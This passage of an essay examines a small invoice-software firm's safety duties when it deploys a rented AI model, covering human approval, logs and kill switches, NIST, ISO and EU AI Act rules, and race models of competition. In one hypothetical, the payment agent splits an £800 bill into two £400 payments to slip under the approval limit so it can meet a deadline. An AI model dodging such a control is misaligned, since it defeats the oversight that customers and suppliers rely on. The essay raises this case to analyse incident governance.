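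The 90 per cent figure is the most doubtful. Ten thousand invoices a month is nearly 480 per working day, so a clerk who took no breaks would have about a minute for each. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study refused dangerous commands 13.6 per cent of the time. If the clerk caught errors at that rate, about 43 of the 50 would already get through, and removing the clerk would add only about seven. If the customer agrees, the firm can measure the real figure by planting known errors among the drafts and blocking the payments.

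Approval is only one way to involve a person. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC distinguishes approval before an action from active monitoring by someone who can intervene in practice, and suggests choosing between them based on factors such as consequences, reversibility and volume. The clerk could approve large bills and monitor small ones by checking a random 5 per cent of them, or 400 a month. This would take less than seven hours a month and catch only about two of the 40 small errors, but it would show whether the error rate was rising. It would also make it riskier for a forger to send many bills for £499.

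### Logs, a stop control and incident reports

After release, the firm needs a record of what version 2 did. For each payment, a useful log holds the original invoice, the model's reading of it, the model version, the limit in force and the name of whoever last changed that limit. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST's suggested actions by the privacy group EPIC, includes preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, and documenting which risks an organisation has accepted. That documentation would show whether anyone at the firm had decided to tolerate 41 errors a month or whether nobody had counted them.

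NIST's framework also provides for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for making clear who is responsible for doing so. A firm of 20 could have a button that halts automatic payments for one customer or all of them, and name two people who may press it at night. Customers should have their own button. The firm also needs to test the button, since payments already queued at the bank may go out after the software has stopped.

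NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the most recent US government advice on what to do when an AI agent acts outside its limits. US agencies have used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in autumn 2026, so the title refers to AI in general. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies recommend collecting evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity and strengthening containment before restarting. They then recommend coordinating with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

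Their definition of a control incident requires significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. A misread decimal point would not count. But suppose version 2 was told to clear the queue by Friday, and it split an £800 bill into two £400 payments that needed no approval. That would fit the definition much better, and other firms that rent the same model would want to know about it.

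The invoice firm should tell the customer and the supplier about either failure. It should also remove private details from an example that reproduces the fault and send it to the upstream developer, because only the developer can correct the model for everyone. It is less settled how much the developer must do in response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

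### What NIST and ISO ask of a small firm

NIST's framework contains 72 outcomes under four headings. Govern covers policies and roles, Map covers context and possible harms, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to test results. Version 1.0, from 2023, is still current, but NIST is revising it after the White House, in a 2025 plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them does not affect the work described under the four headings.

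NIST says that the outcomes are not a checklist, and a firm may select among them according to its resources. If each outcome took half a day, all 72 would take one employee 36 working days, before any repetition. The invoice firm might sensibly select a dozen. It would struggle with the outcome that involves independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, in regular reviews. If only one employee understands the payment code, the firm would have to train another or pay an outsider.

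ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is more formal. It specifies how an organisation of any size should manage its AI work. The organisation needs a policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews and a procedure for correcting failures. It may adjust the level of control to the risks of each use. The 2023 edition remains current, and the European standards body CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026.

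The document costs 225 Swiss francs. The larger expenses are staff time and, if the firm wants a certificate to show its customers, an auditor's fee. A firm that already has an information security management system could reuse part of it, because ISO gives management system standards the same structure.

Neither document sets an acceptable error rate. NIST recommends keeping the remaining risk within a tolerance that the organisation sets for itself. ISO describes its standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation rather than the details of specific applications. A firm could therefore follow both and still release version 2 with 41 errors a month, as long as it had assessed, recorded and accepted them. The suppliers, who bear some of the harm, would have had a say only if the firm had asked them.

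### Can a firm make a rented model safe?

Everything in the walkthrough except the report to the upstream developer happens in the firm's own product, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most safety work belongs there. They argue that whether an action is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email, for example, lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The better defences against fraudulent email are filters, browser protections and staff training, which people developed against human attackers and can strengthen against AI.

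The argument applies well to invoices. A skilful forgery looks like a real invoice, and no amount of work on the model will reveal that the supplier changed its bank account yesterday, because that information is in the accounts software. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers and deployers should be primarily responsible for preventing accidents, which would give the invoice firm a larger role than the experts in the Delphi study gave to companies of its kind.

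A critic could reply that the firm can only put safeguards around the model. It has no access to the model's internal workings or training data, and it can't retrain the model to remove a bad tendency. It may also have little published safety information to consult. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of agents. If the upstream developer's next model has a hidden fault, thousands of products could acquire it in the same week, and the invoice firm's tests might not include the situation that triggers it.

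The reply is sound, but it weakens some practices far more than others. A test supports version 2 only if the model keeps behaving as it did in the test. A limit on daily payments or a ban on adding suppliers works whatever the model does, as long as the firm enforces it in ordinary code that the model cannot change. Similarly, an employer cannot inspect a new cashier's honesty but can restrict the cashier's access to the safe. A firm should rely more on such restrictions the less it knows about its model.

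A narrow-tool firm can also do modest alignment work. It chooses the model's instructions, and "pay each valid invoice once, and leave doubtful ones for the clerk" is a better instruction than "clear the queue by Friday". It can test whether the software follows the better instruction when the two conflict. It can also favor a provider that documents its models, and it can prepare a fallback in case the provider's model fails. Having such a fallback is another of NIST's outcomes.

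These measures would not make a general-purpose model trustworthy for its other users. This worries Narayanan and Kapoor less than it does many researchers, because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and expect a system to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. Someone who doubts that expectation can still accept their advice about invoices, but will want upstream developers to do much more. Premise 4 holds as long as the firm can reduce the harm its own product does.

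### Practices aimed at the industry

The practices described so far mostly benefit the firm's customers and their suppliers. If the firm also has a duty concerning the industry's direction, it needs practices that affect other firms. It could publish its test results, decline to remove approval steps, join shared standards or support regulation. NIST's framework quotes a definition of professional responsibility that refers to influence on "the future of AI", but its 72 outcomes cover little of this beyond sharing information and communicating about impacts.

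Whether such a practice is a duty or merely praiseworthy depends on how much it costs, how far the firm controls the result, and whether anyone could reasonably complain if the firm did nothing. Once the tests exist, publishing their results costs little and is within the firm's control, and others could reasonably complain if the firm withheld them. Customers need the error rates to choose a payment limit, so the firm owes them those figures in any case. It also owes other firms a warning about faults they are likely to share, such as the misread German invoices, because a short notice could prevent many wrong payments. Publishing every unflattering result while rivals publish nothing could reduce the firm's sales, so doing that is admirable rather than obligatory. The firm should not publish a list of the forgeries its software misses.

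Refusing to remove an approval step is harder to classify, because the step may not work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a person must approve every action, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or the product loses to a less safe one. If a clerk catches 90 per cent of errors and an automated check would catch 60, the firm should keep the clerk, chiefly for the sake of customers and suppliers. If the figures are reversed, a firm that kept the clerk only to preserve a custom of human approval would expose its customers to more errors for the industry's benefit, and it has no duty to do that.

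The firm does seem obliged to take a less burdensome step, which is to leave full human approval on by default and let each finance manager switch it off after seeing their own office's error and catch rates. Customers keep their choice, and human approval is removed only when someone decides to remove it.

Taking part in shared standards fits Nefsky's idea of an imperfect duty, which requires enough effort over time but no particular act. If other accounting-software firms have agreed on a common approval rule, adopting it may take a few days' work, and refusing to do so without a reason would be hard to defend. A 20-person firm is not obliged to send an employee to committee meetings for two years, unless the trade association has nobody else who understands payments.

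Support for regulation is the least plausible duty of the four. People at the firm may reasonably disagree about which rules would help, and they wrong nobody by not writing to a legislator. They may even oppose a bill openly. But they have a duty not to mislead, and they would break it by telling legislators that clerks catch 90 per cent of errors when the firm's own tests had found that clerks catch 20 per cent.

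## Whether a firm may wait for the law

A firm might accept that it could adopt useful safety practices now and still prefer to wait until a statute specifies which ones are required. Premise 5 is that waiting for the law does not fulfill the duty.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes waiting look risky. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of the motor car: in the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's worst effect was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

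When version 2 of the invoice software first goes on sale, the firm can change its £500 limit in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether accounts departments will forget how to check bills. Suppose it becomes clear five years later that they do. A customer with 8,000 small invoices a month would then need about 133 hours of clerical work a month to restore manual checking, and its remaining staff might not recognise a suspicious bill.

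Legislators usually want evidence of harm before they act, so laws tend to come late. But acting early means acting with little knowledge of the harms, so the dilemma doesn't simply favour haste. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He recommended choices whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to correct. For the invoice firm, that favours a payment log and a limit that customers can lower, rather than an expensive system built to prevent one predicted disaster.

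### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the broadest AI law, and it has been slow to take effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and it will take full effect in 2028. Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind the invoice firm rents, to the Commission's proposal.

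Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a British invoice firm with one customer in Dublin has to consider it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, one of certain regulated products and that product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Annex III does not list reading suppliers' invoices.

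Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, including those that perform only a "narrow procedural task". The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Version 1 does much the same with invoices, but it doesn't need the exemption because it is outside the listed areas.

The firm would need the exemption if it sold its document reader to a bank to extract figures from loan applicants' payslips. It would have to document why it considered the product low-risk before selling it, and register it in an EU database. The exemption would not apply if the software also profiled the applicants, for example by predicting who would repay.

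Keeping a clerk involved does not change a system's category, because the category depends on the system's purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed this. Human involvement can at most help to show that a listed system's task is narrow. Versions 1 and 2 have the same purpose, so removing the clerk's approval does not change the system's category. The Act's main distinction therefore has little to do with the move toward autonomy.

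A firm's sales material can matter more than its approval steps. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a product's purpose if the company advertises the product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The slogan "Reads any document for any department" would therefore be riskier than "reads supplier invoices".

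### Changing or supplying someone else's system

A firm can also acquire duties by repurposing another company's product. Under Article 25 of the Act, if a firm changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk, the firm becomes its provider, the party responsible for compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original provider must help by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

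Suppliers of models, tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on what information and help they will give. The amendment lets authorities fine companies that breach either duty. If a bank built the invoice firm's reader into its lending system, the firm could need such an agreement even though its product only extracts numbers.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which can extend to a firm that modifies one. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others.

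Suppose the invoice firm fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 invoices of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, making three passes through them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × 14 billion × 60 million, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even the lower of the two fallback thresholds is more than 6,000 times as high.

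The invoice firm therefore has few duties under the Act. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though under the 2026 amendment it need not guarantee any particular level. Version 3 adds a duty because it writes to suppliers, and systems that interact directly with people must generally make clear that they are AI. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The firm also benefits from the Act, which requires upstream developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models.

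For lower-risk systems, Article 95 of the Act provides for voluntary codes of conduct. The EU's AI Office and national governments must encourage makers of these systems to adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. In doing so, they must consider the needs of small companies.

Even firms with high-risk products now have more time to comply. The amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A firm that sells a payslip reader for lending in 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have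 to comply.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A company that makes a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. If a rented model causes the defect, an injured person could have a claim against both the firm that sold the tool and the model's developer. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce.

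The directive matters a good deal to a firm that sells medical dictation software, because a patient can claim if the program records ten times the correct dose and the patient is injured. It matters much less to the invoice firm. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for work. A company that pays a bill twice suffers a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover.

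The customer would have to rely on its contract with the firm, and that contract may limit the firm's liability. A supplier who waits weeks for payment has no contract with the firm, and English negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. The supplier would therefore usually have to pursue the customer, who still owes the bill.

### American laws for large developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also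 takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

If each of the invoice firm's 20 employees brought in $250,000 a year, its revenue would be $5 million, a hundredth of the California and New York thresholds. The firm has also never trained a frontier model, so none of the three laws applies to it.

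The federal proposals also concern frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might help a supplier harmed by a fault in the model itself. None had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

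The invoice firm therefore has little AI-specific law to wait for on either side of the Atlantic. No law or major proposal described here would set an acceptable error rate for its software or specify when a clerk must approve a payment.

### Three ways to regulate firms that modify models

Lawmakers could still decide to cover such firms. Williams and colleagues consider downstream developers a neglected gap in regulation and set out three options for addressing it. Their analysis covers the EU and the UK.

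If downstream developers were regulated directly, a regulator could intervene when one of them made a dangerous change to a model, and well-meaning firms would know what to do. But there are many of these firms. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs burden small companies most, and some of them might leave the market or ignore the rules. A firm might also be unable to find a fault in a model that it can reach only through the original developer's interface.

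A second approach would make upstream developers responsible for limiting what others can do with their models. They could test how customers might modify a model, watch for fine-tuning that removes its safeguards, and vet customers before giving them access. This would concentrate regulation on a few well-resourced companies. But those companies cannot predict every modification, and to protect themselves they might ban useful ones or monitor their customers closely.

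Governments could also rely on liability law and voluntary guidance instead of passing new rules. Liability can cover risks that nobody foresaw, and it penalises only harm that has happened. But injured people may struggle to prove that a developer was careless, and courts develop their rules slowly. Guidance is quick to issue and lets officials test a requirement before making it compulsory, though many small firms may never adopt it.

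Williams and colleagues recommend combining these. Governments should at least issue guidance now, and any rules for upstream developers should cover downstream modifications. Officials should monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose duties on a small group of them. Under one possible test, a firm would be in that group if it modified a regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe it had created an unacceptable risk.

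The invoice firm would probably not meet that test, since teaching a model to read invoices does neither. Only guidance would apply to it, such as advice to choose models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports. Even a proposal designed to close the downstream gap would therefore leave most of the firm's safety work up to the firm itself.

Williams and colleagues observe that even voluntary guidance might influence how courts judge whether a developer took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a well-known American case, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings because neither had a working radio receiver. No statute required radios, and most tug owners had not adopted them. The court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court could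 likewise hold a firm liable for waiting for a statute before testing its software.

### The case for waiting

The EU spent years sorting AI systems by risk and left invoice readers out of the high-risk category, but that does not show that their makers may wait for the law. The category is for significant risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Leaving invoice readers out of it leaves open whether a maker should check how often its product misreads a decimal point, and whether thousands of small products could together change how offices treat human approval. Article 95 of the AI Act also encourages voluntary codes for lower-risk products, which would be odd if their makers had nothing left to do.

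Democratic legitimacy is a more serious concern, because nobody elected the firm's 20 employees to decide how much human control accounts departments should keep. Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, describes assigning responsibility as a political act, because responsibility can bring power as well as burdens. She found that the EU process gave designers and other technical experts responsibility for building ethics into AI without settling whose values they should use. On this view, even a well-meaning firm that steers its industry by its own values makes a decision that belongs to the public.

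This objection is a good one against some conduct, such as refusing to sell a feature that customers want because the firm dislikes where society is heading. It is weak against keeping logs, testing on real invoices or telling customers the error rate, because these practices leave the contested choices to others and give them better information. A firm that waits for the law can also make choices for its customers, as it does when it removes the clerk's approval by default. The legislative process has legitimacy problems too. Hedlund found that competition was the primary value in the EU process, and that industry participants dominated the expert group advising the Commission.

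Law can also give every firm the same rule, which scattered voluntary efforts cannot. Customers could compare products if every firm measured errors in the same way, and careful firms would not have to bear costs that their rivals avoid. Some practices, such as using a standard format for incident reports, are useful mainly when firms share them, so a firm can reasonably wait for a common rule. But testing the software and limiting its permissions protect customers whether or not any other firm does the same.

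A firm that acts early may also guess wrong about what the law will require. A company that hurried to meet the AI Act's August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems saw it move shortly before it arrived. Some details changed too, such as the information that providers of exempt systems must register. A small firm could spend its whole safety budget on documents that nobody ends up requiring. Collingridge's dilemma, which supports the argument against waiting, also gives some support to this argument for it, because it implies that early knowledge is poor.

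Whether a firm may wait depends on the cost of guessing wrong about the law. Suppose a payment log costs £5,000 to build, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a later law will require a different format, which would cost £3,000 to adopt. The expected cost of building the log now is £5,000 + 0.4 × £3,000, or £6,200. Suppose studying the log also helps one customer cut its £9,000 monthly loss under version 2 by a tenth, or £900. The total saving would pass £6,200 in the seventh month, within the 16 months by which the EU's rules for Annex III systems were delayed. By the same calculation, waiting could easily be the better choice for an elaborate compliance programme costing £200,000.

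The last argument for waiting is that voluntary practice may keep legislators from passing a law at all. If firms can point to a set of principles and a few good examples, legislators may conclude that the problem is under control. Firms can then keep setting their own limits and relax them when profits fall. Someone who wants binding rules might therefore prefer that firms do less, so that the need for a law is obvious.

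The fear that voluntary safety measures will delay legislation is reasonable when an industry offers promises in exchange for the withdrawal of a bill, and the mixed record of AI companies' voluntary commitments gives it some support. But it is a poor reason for one firm to leave its software untested. Suppliers would bear the resulting losses, and a few wrong payments are unlikely to prompt a legislature to act. Voluntary practice can also show lawmakers what a requirement costs and whether it works. The EU gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for delaying its rules on high-risk AI, and firms that have tested their products can help write those standards. An invoice firm can reduce the remaining danger by telling officials that its own practice is no substitute for a law.

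### Supporting regulation instead

The firm might argue that it can meet its duty by campaigning for a good law. This has some appeal under Young's model, in which people meet their responsibility for a structure by acting with others. A week spent on a rule that 300 firms must follow may also do more to shape the industry's direction than a week spent on one firm's code.

But campaigning cannot replace care for the firm's own product. A restaurant owner who lobbies for stricter hygiene inspections still has to clean the kitchen. Writing to legislators does not excuse the firm when version 2 has sent a supplier's money to somebody else. Even if the campaign succeeded, the firm would have sold the product for years without the rule.

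Supporting regulation could satisfy the part of the duty that concerns the industry, provided the rule addresses the firm's actual contribution. A public statement in favour of the MONITOR Act would require no sacrifice from the firm and would not affect approval steps in accounting software. It would be much more convincing for the firm to help its trade association draft a code under Article 95 that includes an agreed way to measure errors and keeps human approval on by default.

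## Whether competition excuses a firm

A firm that pays to test its software can lose customers to rivals that skip the testing and charge less. Premise 6 is that this pressure does not excuse neglect. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, attributes the race among the largest AI companies to incentives that can overwhelm moral constraints. But incentives can explain why people neglect a duty without excusing them. A courier who earns more for each extra parcel has an incentive to speed, and the police will still fine him. Competition would excuse the invoice firm if careful work cost more than anyone could reasonably ask it to pay, or if the work achieved nothing while its rivals stayed careless.

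### Why the market may not reward care

Companies usually have three outside incentives to make safe products: customers prefer safe products, courts award damages for harm, and regulators impose penalties. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, argue that all three incentives may be weaker for AI than for other products.

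Customers cannot inspect a complex model, just as they cannot inspect aviation software, so they cannot tell which one is safer and pay more for it. Developers may overestimate the safety of their own systems, and regulators who cannot measure a risk may set rules that are too strict or too lax. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as pedestrians when a car's brakes fail. A company has little financial reason to prevent such harm unless the victims can make the company pay for it.

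The market for invoice software has the same weaknesses. A finance manager comparing two programs can see their prices and speed in a demonstration, but may need months of use to discover their error rates. A supplier whose payment is misdirected is not the software maker's customer, so it cannot switch to a competing program.

If being first is valuable, competition can weaken safety testing, because a firm that cuts its testing moves ahead and gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not keep lowering their safety standards in this way. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum standard to an acceptable level. They also concede that being first may not be worth much, because later entrants can learn from the first company's research and mistakes.

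The result is a collective-action problem only if the firms themselves would gain from all being careful. This may not be true of invoice software. If suppliers bear nearly all the losses, every firm could be content with a careless market and have no self-interested reason to agree to take more care.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and "defect" to mean falling below it. Firms that cooperate in this sense still compete on price and features. With two firms, it is rational for one to cooperate when

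p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is a firm's confidence that the other firm will cooperate. The firm's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only it defects, and d if both defect. Each of the five factors changes one of these quantities in favour of cooperation. The last column of the table applies the factors to invoice software.

| Factor | What it means | A market of many small invoice firms |
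|---|---|---|
| High trust (p) | Each firm expects the others to be careful | Weak: there are many firms, and none can see another's tests |
| Shared upside (a) | Firms gain a lot if all are careful | Moderate: buyers would trust automated payment more, but each firm gets a small part of the gain |
| Low exposure (b) | A careful firm loses little if others are careless | Fairly strong: it loses some sales but not the whole market, unless its profit margin is thin |
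| Low advantage (c) | A careless firm gains little if others are careful | Fairly strong: it can charge less, but it wins no decisive lead |
| Shared downside (d) | Firms lose a lot if all are careless | Weak: other people bear most of the losses until a scandal scares buyers away |

Small firms therefore risk less by acting first than a laboratory in a close race does, but they have less reason to expect others to follow. Trust is less of a problem with approval steps, because anyone with a trial account can check whether a rival's product requires the clerk's approval.

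Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from these factors. The first is to correct false beliefs, such as that safety risks can be ignored or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. The second is to work together on common research and engineering problems, within competition law. Invoice firms could build a shared test set of forged and badly scanned bills, but they could not use the same meetings to agree on prices.

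The third strategy is to open development to outside oversight, which gives firms evidence that their rivals are keeping their word. Full openness is unnecessary and sometimes unwise. The invoice firm, for example, could show its test results to an auditor without publishing its code. The fourth is to reward firms that meet high standards and penalize those that don't. These incentives could be social, economic, legal or specific to AI, such as early access to new computing hardware. An upstream developer could also offer a discount to firms whose products pass a test.

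### A race between two firms

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a mathematical model of a race to dominate a market with AI. In each round, each of two firms works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and proceeds at speed 1.5. The firms divide sales of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, which they share if they tie. A firm that always works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

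Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.5. The payoffs, averaged over the rounds of the race, are as follows.

- Two safe firms share the prize, which is worth 50 a round to each. Each also gets 2 in sales and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51.
- An unsafe firm that faces a safe one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round, and 2.4 in sales. Halving the total for the risk of disaster leaves 76.2.
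- The safe firm in that race wins no prize. It gets 1.6 in sales and pays 1, which leaves 0.6.
- Two unsafe firms get 75 from the prize and 2 in sales each. Halving this leaves 38.5.

A firm gets a higher payoff from unsafe work whatever the other firm does. It gets 76.2 instead of 51 if the other firm works safely, and 38.5 instead of 0.6 if the other firm doesn't. But if both firms follow this reasoning, each gets 38.5 instead of the 51 each would get if both worked safely.

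Han and colleagues ask which way of working spreads in a population of firms that tend to copy whichever firms are doing best. They find that the outcome depends on the risk.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | Unsafe work spreads, and both firms earn more from it |
| 0.5 | 51 | 38.5 | 76.2 | Unsafe work spreads, though both would earn more from safe work |
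| 0.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 45.7 | The same |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | Safe work spreads |

The boundaries between the three regions depend almost entirely on the speed of unsafe work, s. Two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is about 0.33 when s is 1.5. Safe work spreads once it earns more than unsafe work against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78 for the same s. Between these two boundaries, firms pursuing their separate interests reach an outcome that is worse for all of them.

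Trust can solve the problem in only part of this region. At a risk of 0.7, a firm that faces a safe rival does better by working safely too, with a payoff of 51 instead of 45.7. Under the formula from Askell and colleagues, it should work safely if it is at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will. At a risk of 0.5, even certainty that the rival will work safely is not enough, and the payoffs have to change.

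The problem region grows with more competitors. With five firms, its upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from the other four.

### Pledges with and without penalties

If the two firms promise each other to work safely but breaking the promise carries no penalty, the payoffs are the same as before. At a risk of 0.5, a firm that breaks its promise still gets a payoff of 76.2 when its partner keeps its own. The promise may even help the firm that breaks it, by showing that the other firm will be careful. A company can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

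Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added penalties to the model. A firm that pledges to work safely and then works unsafely loses speed. The pledge takes effect only if both firms make it. A firm that declines can work unsafely without penalty, but it cannot easily take advantage of firms that pledge and punish cheats, because they then work unsafely too.

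In one version, an honest firm that punishes a cheat reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and its own from 1 to 0.7. The honest firm is then faster, so it can win the race. At intermediate levels of risk, firms that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats become the most common type. If punishing instead reduces the honest firm's speed to 0, the cheat still moves at 0.5, and some cheats remain in the population. An outside institution can also impose the penalty, with similar results.

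Making the pledge optional also avoids a problem with punishing all unsafe work. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that, when risk is low, such punishment suppresses fast work that would have left both firms better off. Optional pledges leave firms free to do that work openly. Rewards for safe work also avoid the problem.

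A pledge without a formal penalty could still work if customers left firms that broke it. For invoice software, a trade association could label firms that pass a yearly test and publicly withdraw the label from those that fail. The penalty would be efficient in the model's sense, because withdrawing the label costs the association little and could lose the firm many sales. Askell and colleagues suggest that meaningful sanctions may explain why the American nuclear operators' institute has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

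### How the invoice market differs from a race

Firms that make narrow tools rarely compete in winner-take-all markets. Dozens of accounting software firms can stay in business at once, and this year's leader may not lead next year. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly criticizes existing models of competition for mostly assuming a single winner, when advanced AI may support several solutions.

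The original model includes a slower race, which is closer to the invoice market. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only about 0.01 a round, so the firms rely on sales for their income. Han and colleagues also include a chance in each round that customers discover unsafe work and refuse to buy the product.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.2 and the prize is small enough to ignore. If customers never notice unsafe work, a firm with a careful rival earns 1.92 by being careless and 1 by being careful. With a careless rival, it earns 1.6 by being careless and 0.6 by being careful, so it earns more by being careless in both cases. If customers notice half the time, the firm earns more by being careful in both cases, making 1 rather than 0.96 against a careful rival and 1.8 rather than 1.2 against a careless one. The pressure to neglect safety in such a market comes largely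 from customers' ignorance, which the invoice firm can reduce by telling them its error rate.

A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out harm to outsiders. In the main version, a disaster hurts only the firm that took the risk. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which its competitor shares the loss. When unsafe work comes out ahead in the model at low risk, the result therefore reflects only the firms' own earnings. At a risk of 0.2, each firm earns 10.6 more per round if both work unsafely than if both work safely. If suppliers lose more than that from each firm's unsafe work, the firms and suppliers together are worse off.

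Who pays for accidents also matters in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one upstream provider and several downstream firms that compete to sell products built on the provider's AI model. Accidents cost the downstream firms money, through lost reputation or fines, so safety work lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals. Competition then generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

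In Tsoy's formulas, when ten firms sell products halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, a firm that lowers its own costs gains four times as much as the industry does, because three-quarters of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. But competition also weakens a firm's incentive to lower its costs, because each firm sells less in a crowded market. That incentive is less than half as strong with ten competitors in the market as with two. The upstream provider may also invest too little in safety, because its fees do not capture all the benefit to its customers.

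Tsoy's analysis undermines competition as an excuse for accidents that hurt the firm or its customers, but it excludes catastrophic risks. It also gives no reason to expect a firm to take care not to harm a supplier who cannot make it pay.

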